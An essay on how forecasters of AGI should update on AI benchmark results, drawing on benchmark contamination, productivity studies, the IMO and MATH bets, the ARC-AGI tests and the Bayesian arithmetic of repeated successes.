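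OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that o3, one of the company's older models, hadn't reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers looked at each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In one problem, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a programmer could fix the bug perfectly and still fail by choosing another name.

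OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the option from the release notes of a later version of the software.

OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. All three reproduced details of some problems that could only have come from their training. Gemini reproduced much of one problem's description and the exact correction when given only the problem's identification number.

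Faults in the tests lowered scores, while the models' exposure to the answers inflated them. About 82 problems, or 16% of the test, are faulty. If nobody could solve those without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer who had never seen the test would score about 84%. If a model scored 95%, the last 11 points would come from memorization, and a forecaster would be wrong to count them as progress.

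In this case, it was right to explain away the results by saying that the models had seen the answers. This was a good explanation because people could check whether the models could recite some of the answers, and the models could. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed".

OpenAI still thought the test had been a strong signal of progress when it was new, and it didn't estimate how many points the exposure had added. The audit also covered only one benchmark, so it can't show that scores on private or newly written tests are wrong. But it does give another reason to distrust correlations between public benchmarks. A model trained on more of the internet has probably been trained on more of every public test, which would make its scores rise together even if its skills didn't.

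### From writing code to finished software

Better evidence about programming comes from programmers at work, and earlier results were mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which programmers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI. But *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI.

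He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output, which he measured in pull requests (sets of changes a programmer submits for others to check and add to the product). Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month per developer to 44.3.

Not all of that was due to AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. With two stricter methods, they estimated that starting to use AI raised output by an average of only about 14% and 18%, and neither estimate was clearly different from zero. The company also encouraged its developers to experiment with AI and set no limits on their use of it,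 so the researchers consider its gains closer to an upper bound than to a typical case.

With AI, output rose by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller rise could have been chance. Newer projects also use more modern programming languages and tools, so He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the age of the code made the difference. Either way, AI's skill carried over less well to work inside a large, old system, which is a common kind of programming job.

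The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while AI reviewed more and more of them. The share of changes the company later undid didn't rise, so quality didn't obviously collapse, but the study didn't measure the value of the extra code.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked beyond writing code to releasing it, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people had the tools. With all the AI tools combined, developers saved 180% more changes to their code, but worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more finished versions.

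The researchers also checked four large app stores and download sites. New apps had become more common on most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased on any. Perhaps many of the new apps were bad, or people hadn't found the good ones yet.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by bottlenecks. AI writes code very quickly, but people still decide what to build, check the result and release it. From the data they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. To see how strong a limit this is, suppose that code and human effort matter equally and that both start at 1:

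output = (½ × code<sup>−3</sup> + ½ × effort<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

The power of −3 comes from the elasticity of 0.25. If AI doubles the code and people work no harder, output rises by 21%. If AI produces ten times as much code, output rises by 26%, and no amount of code could raise it further. (The researchers' own model has several stages like this one after another.)

A small increase in finished software shows that being very good at one step of a job is far from being able to do the whole job. A forecast of AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work has to cover every step. The increase doesn't show that AI is incapable of the other steps, though. Companies may not have handed those steps over yet, and AI already did much of the reviewing at the company that He and colleagues studied.

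### From engineering to research

Many people who expect AGI soon expect AI to speed up its own development, so its ability to do AI research is particularly important. AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions by themselves) have already beaten human experts at some parts of this research, such as making a small language model train faster. In those tasks, a computer can score every attempt, and the agent can keep trying until its score improves.

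Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on a less clearly defined task. They took the main research question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to powerful computers to write its own paper on the same question. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

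They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty computer set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Twelve of the study's coauthors had made predictions beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered this part had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled what the original authors had tried first.

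The agents made mistakes when those ideas ran into trouble. One had planned to spend around 40 hours exploring three methods but settled on one after five hours. The other was trying to build a detector for data that differed from the data a model was made for. After several attempts failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. One of the original authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failures don't show that success is impossible.

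The agents could have other AI systems review their drafts, and these reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the agents responded by adding qualifications and making smaller claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for using the model unspent.

A sceptic could have predicted this from the argument that training works best where there are many examples and clear right answers. Both are plentiful in debugging and absent when deciding whether to give up on a research idea. The contrast is more informative than failure alone would have been, because the same agent succeeded at one task and failed at the other in the same week.

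The study is small, though, and has several weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues point out:

- The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way.
- Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.
- A fault in the software that ran the agents forced one of them to restart 14 times and the other 5 times, and each restart lost some of what the agent had been keeping in mind.
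- Anthropic had limited the research abilities of its strongest available model, so the team couldn't test it properly.

A repeat of one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, though this agent used up its whole budget in about two days.

It also isn't clear how well a person would have done in six days. The original papers took much longer, and most researchers couldn't produce a good conference paper in a week either. But the agents stopped early with money left, so lack of time doesn't seem to have been their main problem.

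### What a new score predicts

These results count against the broadest form of explaining away. Training on mathematics has made a model better at programming, so the forecaster can't assume that the technique behind a new mathematics score works only on mathematics. If the test was private and the developer didn't train specially for it, she should expect the model to do better on many other written tests.

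She has much less reason to expect it to finish a piece of software without help, or to recognise when a research idea is hopeless. The agents in the research study came from a model that already did very well on written tests, yet they lacked good judgement. Judgement may improve along with test scores, but more slowly, and two research projects are far too few to rule that out.

How much she should change her forecast therefore depends on what she thinks AI still lacks. Suppose she thinks it lacks judgement in long projects. She might give another record in mathematics a 90% chance if AGI is coming by 2040 and an 80% chance if it isn't, in which case the record would raise her estimate of AGI by 2040 from 20% to 22%. If AGI is coming by then, she might also give an agent a 60% chance of soon writing a paper that the original authors would accept, and a 20% chance if it isn't. That paper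 would raise her estimate from 20% to 43%.

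## Saying in advance what would count

Few forecasters say in advance exactly how much a given result would change their forecasts. But some have named a result and said roughly what it would mean, and many of those results have since come in.

### How the Olympiad bet came about

In late 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about whether AI would advance steadily or in leaps. Christiano expected steady progress on any problem many people were working on. Then Yudkowsky came across EfficientZero, a system that learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. He wrote that if the claim was true, it looked like "straight-up falsifying Paul's view".

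The leap looked smaller once Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) examined it. By one outside estimate, the best earlier system would have needed about four times as many frames, and Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought improvements of about four times and two times. DeepMind published similar results almost immediately, so a small team hadn't gotten far ahead of it. Yudkowsky agreed that Christiano had won "a Bayes point".

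Christiano had asked for predictions. Yudkowsky found them hard to supply because, whenever he proposed an event, he felt Christiano was telling him that the present world was too different from the one Christiano's view was about. They did find one event they disagreed on. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning an Olympiad gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

Christiano set out the terms in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The stake was credit as a forecaster, which he measured in bits. One bit is a factor of two:

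if AI wins gold: log<sub>2</sub>(16% / 8%) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

if it doesn't: log<sub>2</sub>(92% / 84%) = 0.13 bits to Christiano

Someone who had trusted the two men equally would give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a gold (a gain of 1 bit), but would give Christiano only about 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky if there was no gold (0.13 bits). Christiano could lose more than he could gain, but each man expected to gain by his own figures. Christiano put the chance of a gold at 8%, so his expected gain was 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or 0.04 bits. Yudkowsky put it at 16%, so his was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or 0.05 bits.

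One commenter thought that doubling Yudkowsky's weight would be far too much, since neither man had studied the question closely, and suggested multiplying it by 1.05. Christiano mostly agreed, saying that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's. He didn't think views of the world usually get falsified "so much as modestly undermined". Another commenter had posted an estimate of 30% based only on intuition, and by the same rule would earn perhaps slightly more weight than Yudkowsky.

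The credit was about whom to trust, but Christiano also said how a gold would change his views about AI. Besides raising his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, it might raise his chance of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in AI's power, from 30% to 50%. He would learn little from a gold about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had worked on getting computers to prove theorems. A silver or bronze wouldn't change his mind about anything.

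### What Christiano said afterwards

Shortly before the 2025 contest, traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, gave AI a 45% chance of gold. Some had argued that a new model doing well on the 2024 problems should count, but Christiano told Manifold that he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he explained what he would accept. The AI had to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours and settle on one proof for each, and nobody could adjust it after seeing the questions. If a company graded its own system, he would accept any verdict that looked defensible.

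He also explained why his 8% might have been too low. His first guess in 2021 was even lower, and he raised it within a week after looking at old problems and the scores needed for a medal, though no AI had improved in that time. He thought people tend to overestimate how hard tasks in their own field are for a machine, and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the question on which they differed most. But he didn't think these were the main reasons his figure was low. Progress in mathematics had been faster than he expected, near the 90th percentile of his forecast.

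The 2025 result met his conditions. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that the company's model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or the internet. Christiano confirmed that the question should resolve as yes.

He doesn't seem to have published a new figure for transformative AI by 2040, however. That isn't necessarily a broken promise. By conservation of expected evidence, his figures from 2022 meant that he should have planned to fall from 25% to 23.7% if AI didn't win gold. Once the chance of gold had risen to 45%, his forecast should have been:

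0.45 × 40% + 0.55 × 23.7% = 31%

If nothing else had changed, his forecast should have been 31% before the contest, and the medal should have raised it by nine points instead of fifteen. He had also said that the update would be smaller if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problem, but not how much smaller.

Other things had changed as well. Well before the medals, he put the chance of a "singularity" by 2040 at about 40%. In 2023 he wrote that if AI won a gold that year, he would expect transformative AI well before 2030. He thought 1,000 to 10,000 times more computing power, with the right training data, would probably be enough to get from Olympiad problems to research that could transform the world. A reader asked how this fitted with the earlier plan to move to a 40% chance by 2040.

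The 2022 plan was therefore out of date by the time anyone could check it. Although Christiano had been unusually careful, it's still impossible to say what his forecast should have been in July 2025. A promise to update on a result works best when the result comes soon, before other evidence has moved the forecast.

### Epoch AI's list

Only weeks before the same contest, Epoch AI (2025) went through the possible results, explained what each would show, and gave odds for several of them.

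Epoch AI gave Google's AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google announced a result, but thought a gold would probably mean little. In 2024 AlphaProof had solved one of the two hardest problems by repeatedly applying the given rule, in a long, tedious case-by-case proof. Epoch AI also gave a 60% chance that a language model would solve three problems. A gold from a language model would show that such models were getting better at proofs, which would help mathematicians but might not mean much more.

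Epoch AI gave a 5% chance that a language model would produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, which are usually the hardest on each day. Solving either of those problems would be at least a major advance in writing proofs.

Two language models then solved problem 3. This was one of the events Epoch AI had given a 5% chance, but it didn't mention that in its later article, which concluded that it had learned little from the contest.

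The article did give a good reason to discount the result. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates Olympiad problems by difficulty, and he gave the 2025 problem 3 only 25 points. The hard problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 got 40, and the one no AI solved in 2025 got 50. In May, a Google model had solved a problem rated 30, and a publicly available model could solve problem 3 given several attempts. The winning models also solved problem 3 much as people do, by trying the obvious thing.

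Chen rates problems by how hard they are for people, so his ratings weren't an excuse for dismissing the AI. Epoch AI had also warned beforehand that medals were a poor measure and that someone would have to examine the particular problems. But it mistakenly judged a problem's difficulty by its place in the contest. If it had instead given a 5% chance to a language model solving a problem rated 35 or higher, that event would not have happened, and its verdict would have followed from its prediction. Its actual verdict was consistent with what it had said about the medal, but not with its prediction for problem 3.

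### Seven milestones

In 2022 someone claimed in an online post that there was a more than 30% chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both worked on forecasting AI, thought this was far too high. Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these seven things would happen by a certain date:

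- AI scores over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.
- AI scores over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- AI solves over 80% of the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test, with one answer to each.
- AI wins an Olympiad gold.
- A company uses at least $1 billion worth of hardware, or an equally enormous amount of computing, to train one model.
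- A robot washes dishes and puts them away about as fast as a person, without breaking any.
- Tesla's self-driving cars make less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered even odds for January 2026, and one person took the bet for $500. For January 2030 they wanted odds of three to one in their favour, and another person put up $1,500 against their $500. At those odds they would profit on average with more than a 25% chance of winning, and Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose. So the 2030 bet hardly contradicted the claim that had provoked it. One commenter pointed out that you could believe the original claim and still sensibly refuse to bet.

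A bet on a long list is also riskier than it looks. If each of the seven things had only a 20% chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of two or more would be:

1 − 0.8<sup>7</sup> − 7 × 0.2 × 0.8<sup>6</sup> = 42%

That summer Google announced a model that did far better on MATH than any before it. Barnett lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, but brought his median date for AGI forward by only a few years. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH. When he eventually downloaded the problems, he found that many were routine and that ordinary mathematical software could solve some of them. He concluded that the test was easier than he had expected, rather than that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics.

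This is the missing update that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen asked for. Barnett may well have been right about the problems, but he had chosen the test himself. A commenter offered to bet again on any test that measured what Barnett had thought MATH measured. Barnett said he didn't know of a good one, and that he didn't want to try again because he had been too careless the first time.

By November he thought he would probably lose. In *Updating my AI timelines*, from December 2022, he wrote that he would "weakly bet" on transformative AI before 2039, unless there were deliberate delays or a catastrophe, or his whole way of thinking about AI was wrong. He conceded in March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December.

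It wasn't clear that AI had reached any of the seven milestones when Barnett conceded the bet. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but he doubted that it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. He conceded because he was nearly sure to lose and thought any win would be on a technicality. He was right to pay, because AI went on to pass all the written tests and win the Olympiad gold, according to a commenter who looked back three years after the bet. It had not yet reached the robot and Tesla milestones.

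Barnett also reviewed his own list and decided that six of the seven predictions had been poor. Anyone who extended the trend in computing power would have expected a company to reach the fifth milestone in time. Programs could pass the tests in APPS without being correct. The distance of 100,000 miles had seemed very long, but most drivers cover more than that in a lifetime. He still stood by the prediction about the robot.

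Over about two years, Barnett's median date for AI that radically changes human life moved from around 2070 to 2047. Losing the bet didn't oblige him to accept the claim he had bet against, though one commenter thought it did and that his update was too small. Barnett had said he was only just confident enough of winning to make the bet worthwhile, so by his own estimate he had nearly a 50% chance of losing. Even if short timelines had made losing certain, the likelihood ratio would have been about 2, enough to raise a credence in short timelines from 10% to 18%. Losing so early was somewhat stronger evidence than losing at all. He had also expected from the beginning a large gap between AI doing well on tests and AI changing the economy, and the two milestones that remained unmet longest were the ones that involved real dishes and real roads.

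### Three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet has said several times what success on his test would mean. When he published the first set of coloured-grid puzzles in 2019, he wrote that a system able to solve them as well as people do could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few examples. In June 2024 Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a model that scored 80% within a year would be AGI. Chollet said it quite possibly would, though he would prefer to see that score from a model trained only on the basic knowledge the puzzles call for.

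In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained it on some of the public puzzles. Chollet called the result an important breakthrough but said o3 wasn't AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He predicted o3 might score under 30% on the next version of the test, while a smart person could still score over 95% without practice.

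ARC-AGI-2 came out the following March. OpenAI's public version of o3 scored about 3%, so Chollet was right about the AI. He may have been too optimistic about people, because their average score in trials was only about 60%, although at least two people solved each puzzle.

A year later came ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the aim, and people can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and verifies the scores:

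| Version | Released | Language models' early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 5% | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

On the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the model on ARC-AGI-3 (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The difference comes from the software that runs the model while it plays. The foundation got the lower score with its standard software, which doesn't favour any company, and the higher one with features that OpenAI had designed to manage what the model retains during a long game.

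The lower figure is better for comparing models, such as Astra with Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30% in July. The higher one is a better guide to what a customer could get Astra to do on games like these. A bet made in March that no AI would pass 90% in 2026 would already be lost on the higher figure but still open on the lower one. A prediction about a test score therefore has to name the set-up as well as the score.

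OpenAI says Astra has saturated ARC-AGI-3, meaning its score can hardly go any higher. The foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

This history can easily look like one of moving goalposts. Chollet said that a score of 80% on ARC-AGI-1 would quite possibly mean AGI. Six months later a model scored 87.5%, and he said it wasn't AGI and released a harder test. AI took five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1 but less than one to do well on ARC-AGI-2, and that success also led to another test.

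But Chollet had reasons to think that the first test was faulty, and he gave some of them before o3's score came out. In 2019 he called the test a work in progress. Early in December 2024 the foundation reported that the entries to a 2020 contest had together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, many of them by brute-force search. So nearly half of the puzzles were weak tests of general intelligence. Later scores confirmed that he had expected too much of ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on it but only 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games, when that test came out. A model that could really learn a wide range of new tasks from a few examples should have done better on the games.

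Chollet was therefore wrong about what his first test measured, but he was right to replace it. In 2025 he also said that he had shortened his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five, because models like o3 could adapt to problems they hadn't seen, an ability he had thought was the main thing missing. He denied that their success was AGI but treated it as strong evidence that AGI was closer. If he had only been moving the goalposts, he would have had no reason to halve his estimate.

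Since December 2024, he has also had a standard that doesn't depend on any one test. He said we'll know AGI has arrived when it is impossible to invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This is a reasonable way to recognise AGI, but forecasters can't use it to judge how close AGI is. Knowing how long each new test stays hard for AI would be more useful for that.

### Bouchard's list

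Late in 2025 a commenter received a list from Yarrow Bouchard of six developments that would go a long way towards showing that AGI might be near, especially if several of them happened. They included:

- AI tools that are profitable for the businesses using them
- cars that drive themselves with no human help
- humanoid robots doing profitable new work
- progress on certain fundamental research problems
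- a language model doing a kind of creative intellectual work that Bouchard had described.

The commenter replied that AI had already achieved five of the six "to substantial degrees". Bouchard thought this phrase could mean almost anything, and that without it most of the items plainly hadn't happened. Waymo's cars, for instance, still had people to help them. The two also understood the first item differently. The commenter pointed out that AI companies' revenue in 2025 was on course to cover what they had spent in 2024. Bouchard had meant the profits of the companies' customers, who might not make money from AI even if the companies selling it did.

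They had no agreed way to settle such questions, while Barnett and Besiroglu had written a paragraph of rules for each milestone. Bouchard's items are closer than a MATH score to what people mean by AGI, but that makes them harder to judge.

By October 2026 the evidence on the first item was still mixed. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of large companies were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies seeing any effect on their operating profit had stayed at 37%. Waymo's driverless cars can still get advice from remote staff, so they don't meet Bouchard's condition. Companies are trying out humanoid robots in warehouses and factories, but there is little public evidence that the robots are worth their cost. On the research problems, Astra's scores suggest that AI is getting better at learning unfamiliar games, though that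 is different from learning a job.

Creative work has changed most. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it hasn't released, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, and mathematicians have barely begun to read them. Bouchard had suggested that an example might count if most AI experts agreed that it fitted the description. A correct proof might still not qualify if it only combines known methods.

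It can also be hard to tell who had the idea. In September 2026 Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, in the New York Times, reports that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

On a strict reading, none of these five things has clearly happened, though the mathematics may turn out to count, so Bouchard can consistently remain a sceptic for now. But the list was meant to allow for evidence against scepticism as well as for it. If mathematicians find important new ideas in the manuscripts, Bouchard should take the possibility of AGI soon more seriously, even if the robots are still useless.

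### Dismissing a result fairly

In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, Michael Vassar, who took the other side of the bet, wondered how winning such bets could lead to "people actually updating". Writing a prediction down helps, but Barnett, Chollet and Epoch AI all did so and then had to explain why a success meant less than they had expected. Some of their explanations are more credible than others.

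An explanation of a result is more credible if the person gave it beforehand. Chollet had already said he cared what the model trained on, and Epoch AI had already said a medal might mean little. Barnett didn't discover that MATH was easy until a model had done well on it.

As with Deep Blue, a good explanation should also predict where the AI will fail. Chollet's did, since he named the next test and a score that o3 might not reach. Barnett could have done the same when the commenter offered him a second bet, but he turned it down. Even an explanation that makes such a prediction is grounds for dismissing AI only until AI passes the new test too. By February 2026 a model had scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, so whatever was wrong with o3 was no longer a reason to dismiss the latest models.

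It also matters whether the person had expected the success. Suppose a man gives AGI by 2040 a 20% chance. After AI passes some test, he says that it had a 90% chance of passing even if AGI wasn't coming by then. If he had believed that beforehand, he would have given AI at least this chance of passing:

0.9 × 0.8 = 72%

If he actually gave it 8%, he must have changed his mind about the test since then. He may have a good reason, as Barnett did after reading the problems. OpenAI had no such prediction on record when it audited SWE-bench Verified, but its findings were still sound. Still, someone who finds he misjudged one test should check whether he misjudged others. Barnett did, and found five more weak predictions on his own list.

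Bouchard may soon have to make a judgement of this kind. If OpenAI's manuscripts turn out to be correct and Bouchard still thinks they contain no new ideas, it would be fair to say so, provided Bouchard also names some theorems that the same model won't be able to prove.

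## How a run of successes should add up

Suppose one AI success justifies raising a forecast from 20% to 24%, and AI then passes nine more tests. A forecaster could make ten updates of the same size and end up much more confident, or she could decide that the later successes give her no new information. The right choice depends on why the successes keep coming. A small invented model makes this easier to see.

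### Three theories of AI progress

The forecaster gives the full capability a 20% chance of arriving within ten years. If it is going to, call it "near". AI developers are about to attempt a series of hard tests, and she has three theories about how they will do:

- Linked progress (20%): passing the tests takes much of what the full capability takes. AI has a 90% chance of passing each test if the capability is near, and a 30% chance if it isn't.
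- Fast narrow progress (20%): developers have become very good at building AI for particular tests. The chance of a pass is 90% whether or not the capability is near.
- Slow narrow progress (60%): developers build for particular tests but usually fail. The chance of a pass is 30% either way.

She doesn't think any of these theories makes the capability more likely to be near. She also assumes that, if she knew which theory was right and whether the capability was near, one test result wouldn't help her predict the next. Her beliefs then describe 100 futures:

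| | Capability near | Capability not near |
|---|---|---|
| Linked progress | 4 futures (AI passes 90% of tests) | 16 futures (30%) |
| Fast narrow progress | 4 futures (90%) | 16 futures (90%) |
| Slow narrow progress | 12 futures (30%) | 48 futures (30%) |

AI passes the first test in 44.4 of these futures on average, and the capability is near in 10.8 of the 44.4. So one success takes her from 20% to 24%. One failure would have taken her to 17%. Here is what happens if AI keeps passing:

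| Successes in a row | Capability near | Linked progress | Fast narrow progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 24% | 19% | 41% |
| 2 | 29% | 18% | 62% |
| 3 | 31% | 17% | 75% |
| 5 | 33% | 17% | 82% |
| 10 | 33% | 17% | 83% |

Three successes do most of the work. Ten leave her at 33%, and a thousand would leave her there too.

### Why the forecast stops rising

In 24 of the 100 futures, AI passes 90% of its tests, and the capability is near in 8 of those 24, or a third. In the other 76, AI passes 30% of its tests, and the capability is near in 12, or 16%. A long series of results can show her only which of these two groups she is in. Once she is sure she is in the group of 24, more successes should not raise her forecast above a third, because they are equally likely under fast narrow progress and under linked progress with the capability near.

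What she mostly learns from the run is that narrow progress is fast. Her credence in linked progress even falls a little, because that theory predicted many successes only if the capability was near, which she thought unlikely. But if linked progress is right, she can now be almost certain that the capability is near. If it's wrong, she is back at 20%:

0.167 × 100% + 0.833 × 20% = 33%

So she would be wrong to dismiss the first success, but by the tenth she has little reason to change her forecast again. The commenter who told Yarrow Bouchard that you can't dismiss every success has a point, but a sceptic who has already updated can reasonably decline to update again.

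It's easy to make the mistake of giving every success the same weight as the first. The first has a likelihood ratio of 54% to 42%, or about 1.29. If she multiplied her odds by 1.29 ten times, she would reach 76%, more than twice the correct figure. By the tenth test she already expects AI to pass, with about the same probability whether or not the capability is near, so the ratio for that test is almost exactly 1.

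To get past 33%, she needs evidence that separates linked progress from fast narrow progress, which another hundred passed tests couldn't provide. Experiments on transfer can, such as training a model on mathematics and testing it on something else. Suppose a result has an 80% chance if progress is linked and a 20% chance if it is narrow. If she gets that result after the ten successes, she goes from 33% to 56%. With the opposite result, she drops to 24%.

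The same experiment would have left her at 20% if she had done it before AI took any tests, because linked progress doesn't by itself mean the capability is near. But she would then have given later successes more weight, and ten of them would have brought her to the same 56%. A forecaster who looks at each piece of evidence separately could dismiss the experiment as irrelevant and the tenth success as nothing new, and miss that together they support a higher forecast.

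### How much depends on one guess

A run of successes can multiply her odds by at most:

1 + (credence in linked progress / credence in fast narrow progress)

Here both are 20%, so the limit is 2. Keep linked progress at 20%, and let slow narrow progress take up whatever fast narrow progress doesn't:

| Credence in fast narrow progress beforehand | Forecast after one success | Forecast after ten |
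|---|---|---|
| 40% | 23% | 27% |
| 20% | 24% | 33% |
| 10% | 25% | 43% |
| 5% | 25% | 56% |
| 1% | 26% | 84% |
| 0% | 26% | over 99.9% |

After one success, these forecasters are all within three points of each other. After ten, some are nearly certain and others have hardly moved, although they all saw the same results and none made a mistake.

This is awkward because few people can say whether they gave a theory like fast narrow progress 1% or 10% five years ago. But the table does limit the theory's use as an excuse. Someone who says after ten successes that developers are simply very good at building for tests can keep his probability near a third if he took that idea seriously beforehand. If he gave it 1%, his probability should now be 84%, unless he has since learned something else that supports the idea.

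Real theories are also less tidy than these. There could be a dozen of them, with progress linked more closely on some tests than on others, and the forecast might then rise slowly for longer instead of stopping at one figure. But successes that share an explanation would still count for less and less, and the forecast would depend more and more on how likely you thought that explanation was at the start.

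### Expecting to change your mind

A forecaster who has repeatedly raised her estimate in response to new results may wonder whether she should have gone straight to the final estimate. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this question in 2023. He was writing about the risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but the same arithmetic applies to forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

Carlsmith had noticed that people became much more worried when a new model such as GPT-4 came out. That makes sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so fast, but some of them had. He imagined someone who is 80% sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her estimate today should therefore be:

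0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

If she says 10% today because the danger doesn't feel real yet, her figures are inconsistent. She is waiting for something she already expects to see. Carlsmith thought he had made this mistake himself. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but some part of him was still surprised when he used them.

This gives a limit on how much anyone can expect to move. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that your credence in AGI by 2040 will reach 30% one day. The other half of the time, the worst that can happen is that it falls to zero:

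0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 0% = 15%

So your credence has to be at least 15% today. More generally, the chance that it will double can't be more than 1 in 2, and the chance that it will grow tenfold can't be more than 1 in 10. No similar limit applies to the chance that a small credence will halve, because it has so little room to fall.

The limit is tightest for people who give very low figures, such as Bouchard, who puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. If seeing an AI that behaved like a playful cat would raise that figure to 10%, the chance of seeing one by then has to be below 1 in 100. The same calculation applies to a sceptic who is waiting for experts to worry or for a paper in a leading journal. If that event is fairly likely and would raise the forecast a lot, the forecast should already be higher.

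But the argument works only if you trust your future self. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is afraid of flying. She knows she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate now. A forecaster who knows she overreacts to impressive demonstrations is in a similar position. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more than his present one, because his future self will have seen more, but he says this is a judgement call.

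He also didn't want people to defend an old number just to look consistent. In 2021 he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and he more than doubled it soon afterwards. By the rule above, he should have given an increase that large less than a 50% chance. He wasn't sure new evidence justified the change, and concluded that the first figure may just have been wrong.

### Forecasts that usually move one way

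A good forecaster can sometimes guess which way her forecast will move. As with Ana's easy half marathon, she can expect to move up most of the time, as long as she would move down much further the rest of the time. Some people say she should never be able to guess the direction, and Eliezer Yudkowsky once complained of watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". Lewis (2023) quotes him in *Rational predictions often update predictably* and explains why this pattern isn't a reliable sign of a mistake.

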